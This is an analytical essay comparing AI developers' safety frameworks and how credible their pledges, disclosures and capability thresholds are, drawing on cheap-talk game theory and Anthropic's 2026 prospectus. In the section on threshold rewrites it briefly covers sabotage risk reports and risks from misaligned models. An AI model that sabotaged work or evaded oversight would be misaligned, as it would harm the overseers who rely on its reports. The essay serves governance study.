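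### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced that promise with three commitments, set out in Appendix A of its policy, that depend on its competitors. All three are about safety measures, but only two involve delay.

Under "Anthropic in the lead," the company makes the promise to delay described earlier. That promise covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Under "Competitors have strong safety measures," Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' risk reduction, and to delay if necessary, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Under "General upleveling," it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to implement, but it will "not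 necessarily delay."

OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, but it may lower them if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

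| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Applies its normal safeguards |
| All close competitors have strong safety measures | Matches or exceeds them, delaying if necessary | Applies its normal safeguards |
| A close competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | Makes no promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, but not to the competitor's level |
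| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Uses its best judgment | Applies its normal safeguards |

OpenAI's promise still applies in full if the company cannot establish what a rival has done. Under the same uncertainty, the conditions for Anthropic's promises to delay may never be met, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest. But if it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because others would pose that risk anyway, it promises to compare its safeguards with theirs in its next Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

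OpenAI's exception has limits, but another company could weaken them. If only two developers had this exception, neither could use it to set its safeguards below the other's. If a third released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level, so long as they judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so rivals can affect that decision without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing that it has lowered its standards.

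### Whether a conditional pledge is truer or only easier to escape

The case for conditional pledges is that they more accurately describe what companies will do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." A company that believes this is unlikely to keep an unconditional promise in a close race. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't follow.

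*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that Anthropic could always revise the older policy and had specifically warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On this account, readers who thought the policy bound the company had overlooked the exception.

Suppose a developer would hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time if it were well ahead but only 10% of the time in a close race, and the two situations are equally likely. Someone who takes an unconditional promise at face value will be wrong half the time, while someone who discounts it to 50% will be right on average but off by 40 percentage points in each situation. Outsiders can learn from an honest conditional pledge when they can rely on the company.

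Anthropic promises to delay when it is ahead, but says it might not stop if a careless rival were close behind. The exception is easier to believe than the promise, because a developer gains little goodwill by announcing it. Outsiders who had expected Anthropic to hold back in that situation should therefore think that less likely, even if they doubt the promise.

The case against conditional pledges is that they can excuse almost anything, because the company making the pledge also judges whether the condition holds. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that *all* the relevant ones have strong safety measures. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five did would be only 33%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence of it. Developers also tend to trust themselves more than their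 rivals, so they can more easily conclude in good faith that the condition has not been met.

Conditional pledges may also be weaker evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose there are 100 careful and 100 careless developers, and outsiders would probably discover a broken promise to stop. Perhaps 50 of the careful ones would make that promise unconditionally, since the rest would worry that they could not keep it, and 20 careless ones would risk it. A developer that made the promise would then have a 71% chance of being careful. If all the careful developers and 80 careless ones would make a conditional version, a developer that made it would have only a 56% chance of being careful.

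GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. If they did, Anthropic would find it even harder to show that all its competitors had strong safety measures, and its own promise would apply less often.

Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether outsiders can tell if the condition has been met. OpenAI's clause is easier to check, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI promises to announce any reduction in its safeguards. Outsiders can only partly check Anthropic's lead, because they can compare released models but not the ones its competitors have yet to announce.

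Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Even if the threshold has been met, the promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach it.

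*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause is real restraint, but it does not by itself show that the company was keeping its promise to delay, because Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations that its commitments do not cover. If it had not paused, outsiders could not have concluded that it had broken the promise, because it might have believed that a competitor was close.

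### Why a promise to disclose can tell outsiders more

A promise to publish information has a due date, but a promise to stop may not come due for years. Anthropic's next Risk Report, for example, is due by mid-February 2027, and anyone will be able to see whether it appears. If it doesn't, outsiders will have reason to suspect bad news, whereas without the promise, a missing report could have meant only that the company had nothing new to say.

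A promise to publish what it finds gives a careless developer something to lose. Suppose any developer gains 2 in goodwill if outsiders believe the promise, but loses 5 if it publishes a serious problem. If it publishes nothing, it loses the same 5 because outsiders assume the worst. A careful developer has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, so it expects to lose 1 and comes out ahead. A careless one has a 60% chance, so it expects to lose 3 and does better not to promise.

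Now suppose a careless developer could gain the same goodwill by promising to stop if it builds a model past the threshold. There is a 20% chance that it will build one while the promise is in force, and a 25% chance that outsiders would find out if it then carried on. Its chance of getting caught is therefore only 5%. The penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter it from making this promise, compared with 3.3 for a promise to disclose.

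Promises to admit reviewers work in a similar way, because a reviewer knows whether the company gave her access. When its policy requires a full external review, Anthropic promises to give reviewers a version of the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions and to ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and their organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic also promises to commission a roughly annual outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures.

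Staff provide another check. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If the public version were misleading and each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of objecting publicly, the chance that at least one would object is 87%. The real figure could be much lower, since colleagues influence one another and may all have shares in the company.

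### When the developer decides what is relevant

The advantage of a promise to disclose shrinks if the company can choose what to leave out. In the example, the careless developer stays silent because it would lose 3 on average by publishing serious problems. If it could omit more than a third of them without anyone noticing, its expected loss would fall below 2, and it would make the promise too. Outsiders could then no longer tell from the promise whether a developer is careless, and the reports would understate the problems.

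Current pledges leave companies a good deal of discretion. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for "major deployments," along with any other context that was decisive in its decision to deploy, but it may summarize or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. It promises to arrange independent tests of a model's capabilities only if it decides that the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible." An outsider who sees no independent test cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its promise or decided that no test was necessary.

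Anthropic promises to report "noteworthy" changes to its safeguards. Its Risk Reports must cover every model it has released and any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company. They must cover other internal models only if Anthropic decides that those models could pose certain risks significantly greater than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also say when it has redacted something and try to explain why, so readers at least know that something is missing.

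Anthropic's own judgments about its models and redactions also determine when it must hold a full external review. Its November announcement was about expected models and the overall pace of progress, so it does not settle whether any model in a Risk Report has passed the automated-research threshold. The Trust can request a review even when one is not required, which makes the promise stronger than it would be if only executives could decide. GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

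A developer can fully keep a promise to disclose and still release a dangerous model. It could publish every test result on time, admit that the model was dangerous, and explain why it thought the benefits were worth the risk. Outsiders would then know about the danger, but they would still need some other way to stop the developer.

### Goals the developer grades itself

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for doing this. Its deadline was January 1, 2027, and it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6. It had built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April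 and September.

Anthropic's goal had a date and a standard of comparison, which makes it more informative than a vague promise to improve testing. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result. It finished three months early, which could mean that it worked quickly or that the goal was too easy, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. A careless developer could set itself easy goals and would want people to be impressed when it met them.

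Readers learn even less from vaguer goals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as "an aspirational north star," a goal that OpenAI cannot miss on any particular date. OpenAI stated an intention that was easier to check in April 2025, when it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, it was still planning the update, although it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Outsiders could notice the delay because both dates were public.

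Publishing goals can still give managers a reason to pursue them, since a missed deadline is embarrassing. That pressure is greatest when the original goal stays on record and someone outside the company can check the result. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it.

### Ranking the six kinds

The ranking orders the kinds of statement, as currently worded, by how far each could shift the view of a reasonable outsider who starts out unsure. Conditional pledges rank above unconditional promises to stop mainly because their exceptions are believable. The order would reverse if outsiders could reliably see when a company had failed to stop.

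| Rank and kind | Would a careless developer want outsiders to believe it? | Would their belief give it a reason to keep its word? | Could outsiders later check? | Possible shift in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Admissions against interest | Usually not, unless the admission is flattering or already public | Does not apply | Often, through incidents or reviewers | Large for present dangers and candor, small for future restraint |
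| 2. Promises to disclose or admit reviewers | Not if it would have to reveal serious problems | Yes, because a missing report looks like bad news | Yes for dates and access, less so for omissions | Moderate to large, but small if the developer decides what is relevant |
| 3. Reports of test results | Yes, if they are reassuring | Does not apply | Partly, by testing released models | Moderate if the developer named the tests in advance, otherwise small |
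| 4. Conditional pledges | Yes, if it can decide whether the condition holds | Yes, if rivals respond by taking more care | Only if the condition is public | Small for the promise, moderate for the exception |
| 5. Unconditional promises to stop | Yes, unless it expects a law to follow | Sometimes, for example if staff would leave after a breach | Rarely, because training is hidden and the developer judges its own safeguards | Small |
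| 6. Goals the developer grades itself | Yes, because it can choose easy ones | Slightly, because missing a goal is embarrassing | The date, but seldom the quality of the work | Very small |

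## Vague capability thresholds as coarse signals

Many promises in safety frameworks apply only after a model passes a capability threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what a developer has promised unless they know where the threshold lies. Most developers describe the threshold with words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which careful readers can interpret differently. Such wording might still be informative, because in the theory of reports a moderately biased speaker can credibly place a model in one of a few broad categories, even though its exact statements would not be credible.

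### How five developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds of five developers. Bold marks terms that someone could count or measure, and italics mark terms that rest on judgment. Anthropic's thresholds come from its July 2026 policy and OpenAI's from its April 2025 policy. The others come from the 2025 frameworks that METR compared.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
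|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Significantly help* people with **undergraduate science degrees** make and use known weapons; or, for novel weapons, replace one of the few **hundred** *world-leading* specialists | None | Replace all its researchers at **no more than five times the cost**; or **double the rate of progress**, if automation *plausibly* explains much of the gain |
| OpenAI | High: give novices *meaningful* help beyond **the tools of 2021**. Critical: help an expert create a *highly dangerous* new threat, or make one **without human intervention** | High: automate attacks on *reasonably hardened* targets. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in *many hardened* systems **without human intervention** | High: match a *highly performant* engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a *superhuman* AI researcher, or a generation of progress in **one-fifth of the time it took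 in 2024** |
| Google DeepMind | Help actors with *low to medium* resources enough to add expected harm at *severe scale* | Help with *high-impact* attacks enough to add expected harm at *severe scale* | Progress *substantially* faster than in the past; or automate any of its AI research teams at *comparable* **cost** |
| Meta | *Uniquely enable*, for example, small groups with *moderate* skill to carry out complex laboratory work | *Uniquely enable*, for example, a fully automated break-in to a company network with *best-practice* protection | None |
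| xAI | Answer fewer than **1 in 20** restricted requests | Covered as malicious use | None |

Even the numerical thresholds require judgment. Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain, so a doubled year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If someone estimated the baseline at eightfold, a 64-fold gain would be enough. A year with a 70-fold gain would count as a doubling under the eightfold estimate but not under the ninefold one.

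Meta's threshold can also move when its rivals release new models. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that offered no more help than a rival's might not meet the threshold, however dangerous both were. OpenAI avoids this for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023.

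xAI's limits are the easiest to check, but they measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. Besides the limit on restricted requests, its August 2025 framework requires a model to lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. If a model answers 1 in 25 restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rewords a request 20 times has a 56% chance of getting an answer. A precise number can therefore tell outsiders less about danger than a vague description of what a dangerous model could do.

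### Broad categories in the theory and in practice

A developer that says its model is below a threshold tells outsiders which interval the model falls in. OpenAI's two thresholds allow three such statements for each danger, the same number as in the earlier example with a bias of 1/20, but three-level scales are common, so the match means little on its own. OpenAI's removal of its Medium level in 2025 is more suggestive. Its o1-preview model had reached that level, but one reassuring category now covers everything below High. This fits the theory, which predicts that a developer that wants lighter restrictions will offer broad reassurance. However, OpenAI may have dropped the level simply because it made little difference to the company's decisions.

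Anthropic's August Risk Report is a clearer example. Zinner quotes its public version as saying that early indicators pointed to an acceleration in AI progress "by less than a factor of 2." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The public statement was accurate, but a reader who thought every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would have guessed 1.5. In the interval model, companies near the top of a reassuring category benefit in this way from being grouped with those at the bottom.

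*Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein 1989) uses Crawford and Sobel's model to explain why the US central bank makes imprecise announcements. In the model, the bank privately knows its exchange rate target. Traders set today's rate partly by what they expect the bank to do later, so an announcement moves the currency immediately. The bank is therefore tempted to exaggerate its target, to move the currency more today without having to follow through in full. Because of this temptation, traders can believe a range but not an exact figure.

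An example with invented numbers shows why. A central bank plans to lower its currency by 4% but wants traders to expect 6%. If traders believed any exact figure, the bank would announce 6%. Suppose instead that it can say only "little change", which traders take to mean 2%, or "a large fall", which they take to mean 12%. "Little change" leaves traders 4 points from the 6% the bank wants them to expect, and "a large fall" leaves them 6 points away, so the bank truthfully says "little change".

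The central bank in Stein's model knows the goals it is reporting on, but a developer may have measured its model's abilities badly, so a vague statement from a developer may reflect ignorance as well as strategy. Traders can learn what the bank's phrases usually mean by watching what happens to the exchange rate, whereas outsiders seldom learn how dangerous a model really was. The bank also chooses its words when it has something to announce, while a developer publishes its categories in advance and decides later how they apply.

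### Other reasons to be vague

Developers may not know how to be more precise. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of AI risk is still evolving. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's work makes this explanation more credible because METR has no models to sell. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, after extensive access to Anthropic's data, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Even with that much data, an outside evaluator could not say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two.

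A developer that California can penalize for breaking its framework also has a legal reason to word it loosely, which may be why Anthropic's compliance document has so little detail.

A developer may also want room to reinterpret the threshold when a model approaches it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. But he also expects them to act as if a model had crossed the threshold if it is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was trying to capture. He thinks changing a rule in response to a pending event should require much stronger justification than it does now.

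These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | As measurement improves | As a model nears the line | Where wording should be vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories are all that outsiders would believe | Categories stay broad | No change unless the bias changes | Dangers on which the developer and outsiders disagree most |
| Scientific uncertainty | Wording sharpens | No change | Dangers that are hardest to measure |
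| Legal caution | No change | No change | Documents that a court can enforce |
| Room to reinterpret | Wording stays loose | Wording loosens or the line moves up | Terms that decide whether a costly safeguard applies |

The current wording of the thresholds gives mixed support to the first explanation. If it were right, we would expect finer categories for AI research than for misuse, because developers and the public agree most about avoiding a loss of control, which faster AI research could bring closer. Thresholds for AI research contain the most numbers, but OpenAI uses two levels for every danger, and Anthropic has two for biological weapons and only one for AI research. Anthropic also says AI research is easier to assess than other fields, which may be a simpler reason for the numbers.

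### What happened when developers rewrote the thresholds

Anthropic's changes are the best test, because Anthropic publishes a log of them. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety margin to allow for models being scaled up. In October 2024, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic had committed to a precise-looking margin that no one could reliably measure, as the scientific explanation would suggest.

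In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that set these thresholds with a version that kept only a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

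The lower line disappeared just as models were approaching it, which fits the idea that developers want room to reinterpret thresholds. But part of the safeguard attached to that line remains. The old policy required a company whose model crossed it to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the line. The new policy also has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and it requires Anthropic to cover that risk in its Risk Reports.

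The February version set the remaining threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." In April, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The new wording is clearer, but it probably chooses the harder of the two conditions to meet, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

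By July, the policy required the doubling to exceed both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It also had to be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounted for a substantial part of the gain. But the policy was now easier to trigger in one respect, because the company could "observe or expect" the doubling.

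Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons became easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. In February, it covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the weapons' consequences need only be comparable to or worse than the pandemic's, but the model must also be able to replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help.

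The definitions therefore became more detailed while the tests became less useful. Webull carried a report that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The extra detail more likely came from borderline cases, which exposed ambiguities that nobody had needed to resolve while models were far below the threshold. Better measurement cannot explain it. Developers that want room to reinterpret their thresholds can benefit, because they resolve the ambiguities after learning which answer would suit them.

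### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

The AI research threshold first became a close call in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a set of notes on the model's system card, records that Anthropic's index of capabilities was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the acceleration was taken to have started. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and so concluded, with less confidence than ever, that the model had not crossed the threshold. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it either.

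The company changed its position over two weeks, in successive versions of the prospectus for its share sale. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected of future models.

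METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) between the last two versions. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evaluators' newer assessment as showing that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

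Anthropic could easily have avoided declaring its own threshold met. METR's range extended well below two, and the company could have continued to credit its human researchers. Instead, it used the flexible word "expect" to declare that it had met the threshold. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that developers keep thresholds vague so they never have to admit crossing one.

But the declaration may have hurt Anthropic less than it appears. Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, because its promise to delay also depends on its lead. Investors may also take faster research as good news. If they do, outsiders should expect the alarming category to cover a wide range of cases, as in the earlier example of a developer that gains from seeming powerful. METR had also made much of the news public before Anthropic spoke.

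Legal caution best explains why the declaration appeared in Anthropic's prospectus. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, including by omitting something important, so caution there favors disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Because of the potential liability, the statement was not cheap talk in the strict sense, and outsiders have more reason to believe it than if it had appeared only in a blog post. OpenAI's August announcement that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical was not made in a comparable legal setting.

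Outsiders still learned little about how far past the threshold Anthropic was. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR says it could not share some material, including Anthropic's forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

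The missing date matters because the policy sets no limit on how far ahead the company may look. If AI progress were 1.5 times the baseline and that multiple grew by 10% each quarter, it would reach 1.8 in six months and 2.2 in a year. With the same evidence and forecast, a company looking a year ahead would declare the threshold met, but one looking six months ahead would not.

### When the developer can move the boundary

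The theory explains why a developer would use a few broad categories, but not why it would leave the boundaries between them unclear. "Danger above 0.7" is a broad category with an exact boundary, while readers may not agree on where "meaningful help" begins.

A threshold does not strictly need a formal definition. In the interval model, the developer's interests determine the boundary, and outsiders who know the developer's bias can calculate it. With a single threshold and a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.7. Outsiders respond to "not met" with a restriction of 0.35 and to "met" with 0.85, and the developer has no reason to misreport which side its model is on.

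Now suppose a rival catches up and the developer's bias rises to 0.3 without outsiders knowing. If its model has a danger of 0.85, the developer would like a restriction of 0.55. It can get 0.35 by saying "not met" or 0.85 by saying "met", so it says "not met" because 0.35 is closer to what it wants. It will say "not met" about any model with a danger below 0.9, in the same words as before.

| Where the developer draws the line | Outsiders' expected squared error |
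|---|---|
| Outsiders hear nothing | 0.083 |
| At 0.7, as they expect | 0.031 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, at random, and outsiders allow for this | 0.037 |
| At 0.9, while they think it is at 0.7 | 0.071 |

If a developer's reading of its threshold varies randomly, outsiders still get 88% of the benefit of a fixed line. They get only 24% if the line shifts in the developer's favor without their knowledge. If they discovered that the bias was 0.3, they could learn nothing from the threshold, because 0.3 is above the limit of 1/4 found earlier. Vague wording is thus a much bigger problem when the company that benefits from a lenient reading also chooses the reading. Under Anthropic's policy, a designated member of staff makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation," and a model counts as highly capable only if the company concludes that it has crossed the line.

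Outsiders can partly infer where a threshold lies from how a developer has applied it. Anthropic considered the threshold unmet in July, when its own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and met in November, when METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. The baselines differ, but these decisions suggest that Anthropic does not need overwhelming evidence of a doubling to declare one. Such precedents are useful only while the definition stays the same, and Anthropic reworded this threshold at least twice in 2026. Anthropic could keep them useful for longer by reporting how each new model compares with both the old and new definitions.

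## One statement heard by regulators, investors, customers and staff

Anthropic used a prospectus, which companies write for potential investors, to declare that it had met its threshold for automated research. Regulators, customers and employees can read a prospectus too, and news that pleases one audience may alarm another. Addressing them all at once may force a developer to be honest when it would have misled each of them in private. It may also keep a developer from telling one audience the truth because another would hear it.

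### Two audiences that react differently

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how a second audience can change whether a statement is credible. In one example, a firm wants a high bond rating and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would tell the rating agency that profits were high and the union that they were low, whatever its actual profits, so neither should believe it. If both hear the same statement, a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other, and the firm may do best to tell the truth.

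A developer can be in the same position if powerful models are also dangerous. Suppose it knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. Regulators restrict models they believe are powerful, while investors put more money into them. The table shows what the developer gains or loses from each audience believing the truth instead of the opposite.

| The model is | Regulators | Investors | Both together |
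|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Weak | +2 | −1 | +1 |

In a private meeting with regulators, a developer with a powerful model would lose 2 by admitting it, so it would claim that the model was weak. In a private meeting with investors, a developer with a weak model would lose 1 by admitting it, so it would claim that the model was powerful. Neither audience therefore learns anything from these private claims. In public, the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing. Telling the truth then leaves it better off by 1 than lying, whichever kind of model it has, so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

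Now suppose that regulators would impose heavier restrictions, so that the developer loses 4 instead of 2 by admitting that its model is powerful. Suppose also that a developer with a weak model gains 1 when investors know the truth, perhaps because they would sue if they found out later. Investors can believe what the developer tells them privately, since it gains from being honest whether its model is powerful (3) or weak (1). But if a developer with a powerful model told the truth in public, it would lose 4 with regulators and gain only 3 from investors, so it would say that the model was weak. Investors therefore learn nothing from a public statement because regulators hear it too, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

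The same figures can produce all five cases. In each pair, the first number is for a powerful model and the second is for a weak one.

| Case | Regulators | Investors | Both together | When the developer can be believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +1, +2 | +3, +1 | +4, +3 | Always |
| One-sided discipline | −2, +2 | +3, +1 | +1, +3 | By investors in private, and by both in public |
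| Mutual discipline | −2, +2 | +3, −1 | +1, +1 | Only in public |
| Subversion | −4, +2 | +3, +1 | −1, +3 | Only by investors in private |
| No communication | −4, +2 | +3, −1 | −1, +1 | Never |

If the developer would be honest with each audience separately, all the figures are positive and so are their sums. It would therefore be honest in public too. This guarantee holds only when the world has two possible states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three and finds cases where private statements can convey information but no public statement is credible.

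The analysis also assumes that investors care only about how powerful the AI model is, not about what regulators do to it. In practice, investors who expected a ban would pay less for a powerful model. If that reduced the developer's gain from investors from 3 to below 2, public honesty would fail in the first example.

Even when a developer could be honest in public, it may prefer to say nothing. Suppose regulators restrict a model only if they think it is more than 60% likely to be powerful, while investors put in more money if they think it is more than 40% likely. If both start at 50%, a developer that stays silent avoids restrictions and gets the extra money. With the figures for mutual discipline, a developer that stays silent gets 3 if its model is powerful and 2 if it is weak, but only 1 in either case if it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows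 which of two employees will be promoted and says nothing so that both will stay. A law requiring developers to publish something would solve this problem only if an empty statement did not satisfy it.

There is some evidence that people respond to a second audience as the theory predicts. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play these games for money. In the mutual-discipline game, speakers told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% with one listener alone and 63% with the other. In the subversion game, adding the second listener reduced truth-telling from 97% to 80%, a smaller fall than the theory predicts.

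Listeners were less skilled than speakers. In the game with one-sided discipline, speakers told the truth 92% of the time, but the listener whose interests conflicted with theirs acted on the message only 17% of the time. That listener seems to have overlooked that the other listener's presence gave the speaker a reason to be truthful. Regulators could make the same mistake if they dismissed a developer's public statement as self-serving without considering how lying could hurt the company with investors.

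### Averaging the biases

Danger is usually a matter of degree, and Crawford and Sobel's model represents it on a scale from 0 to 1. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends that model to a speaker with two listeners. In private, the speaker tells each listener as much as if the other did not exist. In public, a speaker who cares equally about both listeners behaves as if facing a single listener whose bias is the average of their biases.

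For example, suppose regulators treat a number as a measure of a model's danger, and investors treat the same number as a measure of its power. The developer would like regulators to respond as if the number were 0.3 lower, and investors to respond as if it were 0.2 higher. A public statement moves both responses together, so the developer's best compromise is for everyone to respond as if the number were 0.05 lower. This is the bias of one twentieth from the earlier example, which allows three messages.

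| | Regulators' expected squared error | Investors' expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | 0.083 (they learn nothing) | 0.061 (two messages) |
| One public statement | 0.016 (three messages) | 0.016 (three messages) |

Public talk is much better for both audiences here because the developer wants to mislead them in opposite directions. If the developer did not want to mislead investors but wanted regulators to respond as if the number were 0.5 lower, the average bias would be 0.25. Investors could then learn the exact number in private, but neither audience could learn anything from a public statement.

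The result also depends on how much each audience matters to the developer. If regulators mattered three times as much as investors in the first case, the bias would be 0.175 towards understating the danger, and only two messages would be possible. If investors mattered three times as much, the bias would be 0.075 towards exaggerating it. Investors presumably mattered a great deal to Anthropic in the weeks before it sold $81.3 billion of shares, but they mostly have power over the share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders.

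Developers can also combine public and private statements. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the speaker has no conflict with the first listener and a bias of 1/4 with the second. A developer in this position might announce publicly whether its model's danger is above or below 0.73. It would then privately tell the first listener, such as a long-standing investor, the exact number only if it is above 0.73.

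If the investor learned the exact number in either case, the public announcement would affect only regulators, and the developer would always announce that the danger was low. Withholding the number after a low announcement gives the developer a reason to admit when the danger is high, because only then can it be precise with the investor. The developer's expected loss is 0.129 with this arrangement, compared with 0.135 if it speaks only in public and 0.146 if it speaks only in private. The gain is small, but the example shows that regulators can benefit from a private conversation they do not hear.

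### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a prospectus is a useful check on what executives say in essays and interviews. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that, for five years, talking about existential risk had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic. The company would now have to describe that risk in a document that its officers and directors sign.

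This check works better on reassurance than on alarm. Shareholders sue when a company conceals a danger that later costs them money, but they have little reason to sue over a warning about a disaster that never happened. Suppose every company with serious worries about catastrophe would put a general warning in its prospectus, and 80% of those without such worries would do the same on their lawyers' advice. A reader who saw a 50% chance that a company was seriously worried should raise that only to 56% after seeing the warning.

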